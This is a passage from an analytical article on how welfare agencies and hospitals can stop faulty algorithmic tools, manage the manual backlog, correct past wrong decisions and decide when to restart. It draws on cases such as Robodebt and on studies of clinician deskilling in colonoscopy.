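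Rotterdam began using its model in 2017 to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It suspended the model within months of the auditors' report, much faster than the Australian government acted on Robodebt. But by then the model had been in use for about four years. Recipients did not know their scores, so they could not report one that looked wrong, and an investigation that found nothing would have looked like a routine check.

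These cases differ from the Michigan hospital partly in who suffered from the fault. At the hospital, the nurses received the excess alerts themselves and could complain to colleagues with the authority to stop them. Wrong debts and cancellations harmed welfare claimants, whose complaints reached the agency one appeal at a time. An agency can correct for this by counting successful appeals with the same cause and setting a separate threshold for that count at which it stops the system.

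### What hospitals now plan for

American hospital guidance has begun to cover emergency stops, though unevenly. Joyce and colleagues recommend that before launching each tool, hospitals define safety measures and thresholds, plan how to pause or disable the tool, and arrange a substitute way of working. They do not suggest threshold values or a maximum time for a stop.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published less specific advice in 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* recommends that hospitals monitor their tools, report safety events and agree on channels for telling vendors about problems. It sets out no procedure for pausing a tool, and the only incident response plan it calls for covers data breaches and other security incidents. A hospital could therefore follow all of this advice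 and detect a fault promptly without having authorised anyone to act on it.

The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification based on this work. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it covers five areas, including governance and monitoring, and assesses the hospital rather than its individual tools. CHAI (2026) released more detailed governance playbooks in May. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, lists eight topics from them. These include risk assessment and the management of outside suppliers, but none is specifically about emergencies.

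Sudipto Srivastava, chief data officer at Montefiore Health System in New York, told Becker's Hospital Review that healthcare organisations are much better at adding technology than removing it. Bruce (2026), in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders now want a way to stop a tool to be designed before its launch. That is the right time, because the hospital can still refuse to buy a product it cannot switch off. But these leaders are describing their own approach, so their accounts do not show how common it is or whether the switches work.

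The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals hold a practice exercise at least once a year and test each type of incident at least every two years. Its template for reports to the hospital's board has an entry for whether staff have exercised the plan but none for how long a stop took. None of these documents gives results from a drill or a measured time to stop. In Michigan's case, the published interval of three to four weeks runs from the first COVID-19 admission to the pause, so it does not show how long the hospital took to act after the nurses complained.

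A tabletop discussion can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but staff have to use the switch to find out whether it works. A hospital could do this in a live drill on a low-risk tool, such as one that drafts routine messages. Staff would report an invented fault without warning the person on call beforehand, and an observer would time each step until a test message produced no draft. The hospital should run at least one such drill at night or on a weekend, when the people who know the system best are least likely to be there.

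## Manual work after a shutdown and correction of past decisions

Cases keep arriving after staff switch a system off, so whether the shutdown reduces harm depends on the fallback procedure for handling them. If that procedure is poor, the institution may only replace wrong decisions with late ones. It still has to correct the wrong decisions it made before the shutdown.

### A backlog of 3,200 cases

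Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 cases a day. A reviewer needs 4 minutes per case with the system and 12 minutes without it. Nine reviewers working eight hours have 4,320 minutes between them, enough for 1,080 cases with the system but only 360 without it. The backlog therefore grows by 640 cases each day the system is off.

A five-day stop leaves a backlog of 3,200 cases. With the system back on, the reviewers can finish only 80 more cases a day than arrive, so they need 40 working days to catch up. In general, if D cases arrive each day and staff can finish M by hand or C with the system, they need n(D − M)/(C − D) days to clear the backlog from a stop of n days. An agency with little spare capacity in normal times will recover slowly from even a short stop.

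The agency can respond in several ways.

| Response | Cases finished per day during the stop | Backlog after five days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 3,200 | 40 |
| Spend one minute sorting each new case by urgency | 277 | 3,617 | 45 |
| Use a 4-minute manual check for 500 simple cases a day | 693 | 1,533 | 19 |
| Add three temporary reviewers after the restart | 360 | 3,200 | 7 |
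| Add 16 temporary reviewers during the stop | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting cases makes the backlog longer, but it lets the agency help people without income first. Sorting takes less time if the claim form already shows who has no income. Simpler rules save a lot of time, though a shorter check will probably miss more errors. Temporary staff are useful even if they arrive late, because each can finish 120 cases a day with the system and only 40 without it. The table is based on temporary staff working as fast as regular staff.

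Provisional payments don't reduce the backlog, but they make waiting less harmful. If the agency pays £200 to each of the 3,200 people in the queue and 5% turn out to be ineligible, it has put £32,000 at risk so that 3,040 eligible people have some money while they wait. Hospitals have no direct equivalent, although they can sometimes give a patient a precautionary test or treatment.

### When tighter review is better than stopping

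If each case still waiting at the end of a day counts as one day of delay, the five-day stop causes about 72,000 days of delay, nearly 90% of them after the system is back. Suppose the fault would have caused 50 wrong decisions a day that reviewers missed, or 250 over the five days. Stopping is then worthwhile only if one wrong decision does more harm than 288 days of delay spread across other people. If the agency has three temporary reviewers ready for the restart, this threshold falls to about 79 days. A better-prepared agency can therefore justify stopping for a less serious fault.

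A partial stop may avoid the choice. If the fault affects only 100 recognisable cases a day, reviewers can handle those by hand and use the system for the other 900. This takes 4,800 minutes, the daily capacity of ten reviewers, so the agency needs one extra person instead of 16. But if staff cannot tell which cases are affected, they have to check every output more carefully. At 8 minutes per case, nine reviewers can finish only 540 a day, and a backlog builds up while the agency is still using a faulty system.

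Tighter review makes most sense when delay is dangerous and reviewers can recognise the error. Stopping the system makes more sense when a wrong decision takes effect at once and is hard to reverse.

### Whether staff can still do the work

The figure of 12 minutes holds only if reviewers can still work unaided. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that staff who rely on a system for a long time may lose skills, which makes the manual fallback worse. It tells hospitals to check for this when they introduce a tool and every year afterwards.

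The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

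The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

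The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing data important and adds that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after adjustment. The largest drop was at the centre with the highest initial detection rate, where chance alone would make a fall likely.

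Okumura and colleagues (2025) did not find the same loss in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, but the endoscopists could have improved with experience during that time, which might have hidden some loss of skill.

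*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The study measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
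| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced group's result is statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors had all gained experience since the first phase, and some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

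Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If that is right, performance would be worst in the first days of a shutdown. But the Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, and their detection did not decline, so this explanation is uncertain.

A shutdown can also reduce detection even if doctors have lost no skill, because they no longer have the tool's help. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals in which AI increased adenoma detection among endoscopists of every skill level. In Norway, only the less experienced doctors benefited. A hospital that has to switch off such a tool might therefore give its less experienced doctors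 longer appointments or more supervision.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI for one part of a task may put more effort into other parts. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the institution does not preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation without AI and measuring performance separately with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

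Regular practice would also show an institution whether its fallback procedure works. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to test the procedure at least once a year, have staff show they can carry it out, and keep enough people and equipment to sustain it for a set period. The benefits agency could give each reviewer a few manual cases every week and record how long they take. If the average is 16 minutes rather than 12, the agency can process 270 cases a day by hand instead of 360.

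### Evidence from computer outages

Few researchers have measured what happens when an institution switches off only its AI, but hospital computer failures provide indirect evidence. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched about 80,000 American patient safety reports and found 76 incidents linked to periods when electronic records were unavailable. In nearly half of them, the hospital had no procedure for such periods or staff did not follow the one it had. These reports show how fallback procedures fail, but not how often, because staff do not report every outage or error.

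Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an institution's computers and demand payment, can last for weeks. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that American hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer Medicare patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four.

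Nearby hospitals can also be disrupted. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments during a month-long attack on a neighbouring hospital group. The median waiting time in the two departments rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. Hospitals that plan to send patients elsewhere during a shutdown therefore have to account for the receiving hospitals' capacity.

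Turning off only the AI should usually do less damage than a ransomware attack, because staff still have patients' records, test results and electronic orders. The deaths during ransomware attacks are therefore not an estimate of what would happen if a hospital turned off its sepsis alerts. But an AI-only stop can be harder to notice than a records outage, and a nurse who missed the announcement may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. The screen should show clearly that the tool is off.

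### Finding and correcting past decisions

Stopping the system does not help the people it has already harmed. In the earlier example, a benefits agency stopped software that mistook holiday pay for regular wages. Suppose its audit log shows that the fault began with a rule change on 1 March and that officials have suspended 600 people's payments on the software's recommendation since then. The agency has to start its review from 1 March rather than from the date of the first complaint.

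The agency should suspend enforcement before it knows which decisions were wrong. It should restore payments, stop collecting related debts and penalties, and tell debt collectors and other agencies to do the same. Some people will receive money they are not entitled to, but waiting for the review would prolong the harm to everyone else.

Different officials then decide the cases again, starting with the people in greatest need. They see the original evidence and any newer documents, but not the software's recommendation or the first decision. The 600 cases take 120 hours at 12 minutes each.

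The agency could save time by checking only the cases with one-off payments, but it could miss errors if it hasn't understood the whole fault. Suppose there are 90 such cases. Even if officials also check 100 of the other 510 and find no errors, about 12 of the remaining 410 cases (3%) could still be wrong. Reviewing those 410 takes only 82 more hours, so the shortcut is hard to justify.

The review must also cover people the system should have flagged but did not. A benefits agency may have overpaid them, and it could decide not to recover money they received because of its own mistake. In a hospital, they may have an undiagnosed disease. The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to identify which patients a fault may have affected and which clinical decisions relied on the system's output. Doctors can reread stored scans before recalling patients, which spares many healthy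 people an unnecessary test.

People should not have to apply for a correction when the institution can identify those affected itself. The agency's letter should explain the mistake and the new decision, and say when the person will receive the money. It should also explain how to claim for further losses, such as bank charges or rent arrears.

After its childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands relied on parents to apply for compensation. The government offered €30,000 to each parent who passed a short initial check, with a fuller review of individual losses to follow. About 69,000 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many were still waiting for the full review in 2025. The flat payment helped parents before that review was finished, but requiring applications could exclude those who did not know about the scheme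 or no longer trusted the authorities.

Reviewing each decision individually is sometimes not worth the delay. In 2020, the Australian government announced that it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 Robodebt debts because the method behind them was unlawful. An agency could also cancel a whole class of decisions if it knew that most were wrong. In Michigan, for example, 85% of the fraud findings that the computer made without human involvement were wrong.

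### Conditions for a restart

A growing backlog pressures managers to restart the system too soon. In the agency with nine reviewers, every extra day of testing adds 640 cases, which take eight working days to clear. The agency should set the conditions for a restart before it needs them.

The team first has to find the cause of the errors. A good explanation should predict which other cases went wrong. If engineers think holiday pay is the problem, they can list the suspensions they expect to be mistaken and compare the list with the results of the re-review. If officials find many errors not on the list, the engineers have missed something.

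The team then runs the repaired software on every case that officials found to be wrong and on a random sample of cases it had handled correctly. The sample is needed because software that never recommended a suspension would pass a test that used only the wrong cases. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also wants hospitals to reconsider the tool's risk level, which could mean closer monitoring.

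The system can return in stages. Engineers might first run it without showing staff its outputs, as San Diego did before launching its sepsis alerts. The agency could then use it for half of the daily cases, chosen from groups the fault never affected. With the other half done by hand, nine reviewers could finish about 693 cases a day, so the backlog would grow half as fast as during the full stop. During this period, experts should check a larger sample of outputs, and the agency should stop the system again at a lower error rate than usual.

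Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to make a person accountable for each tool. That person should approve the restart in writing and include the test results, the remaining known errors and the date of the next check. The manager responsible for clearing the backlog is a poor choice because they are under pressure to restart. Whoever decides needs both legal and technical advice, since no software repair could have made Robodebt's use of averaged income lawful.
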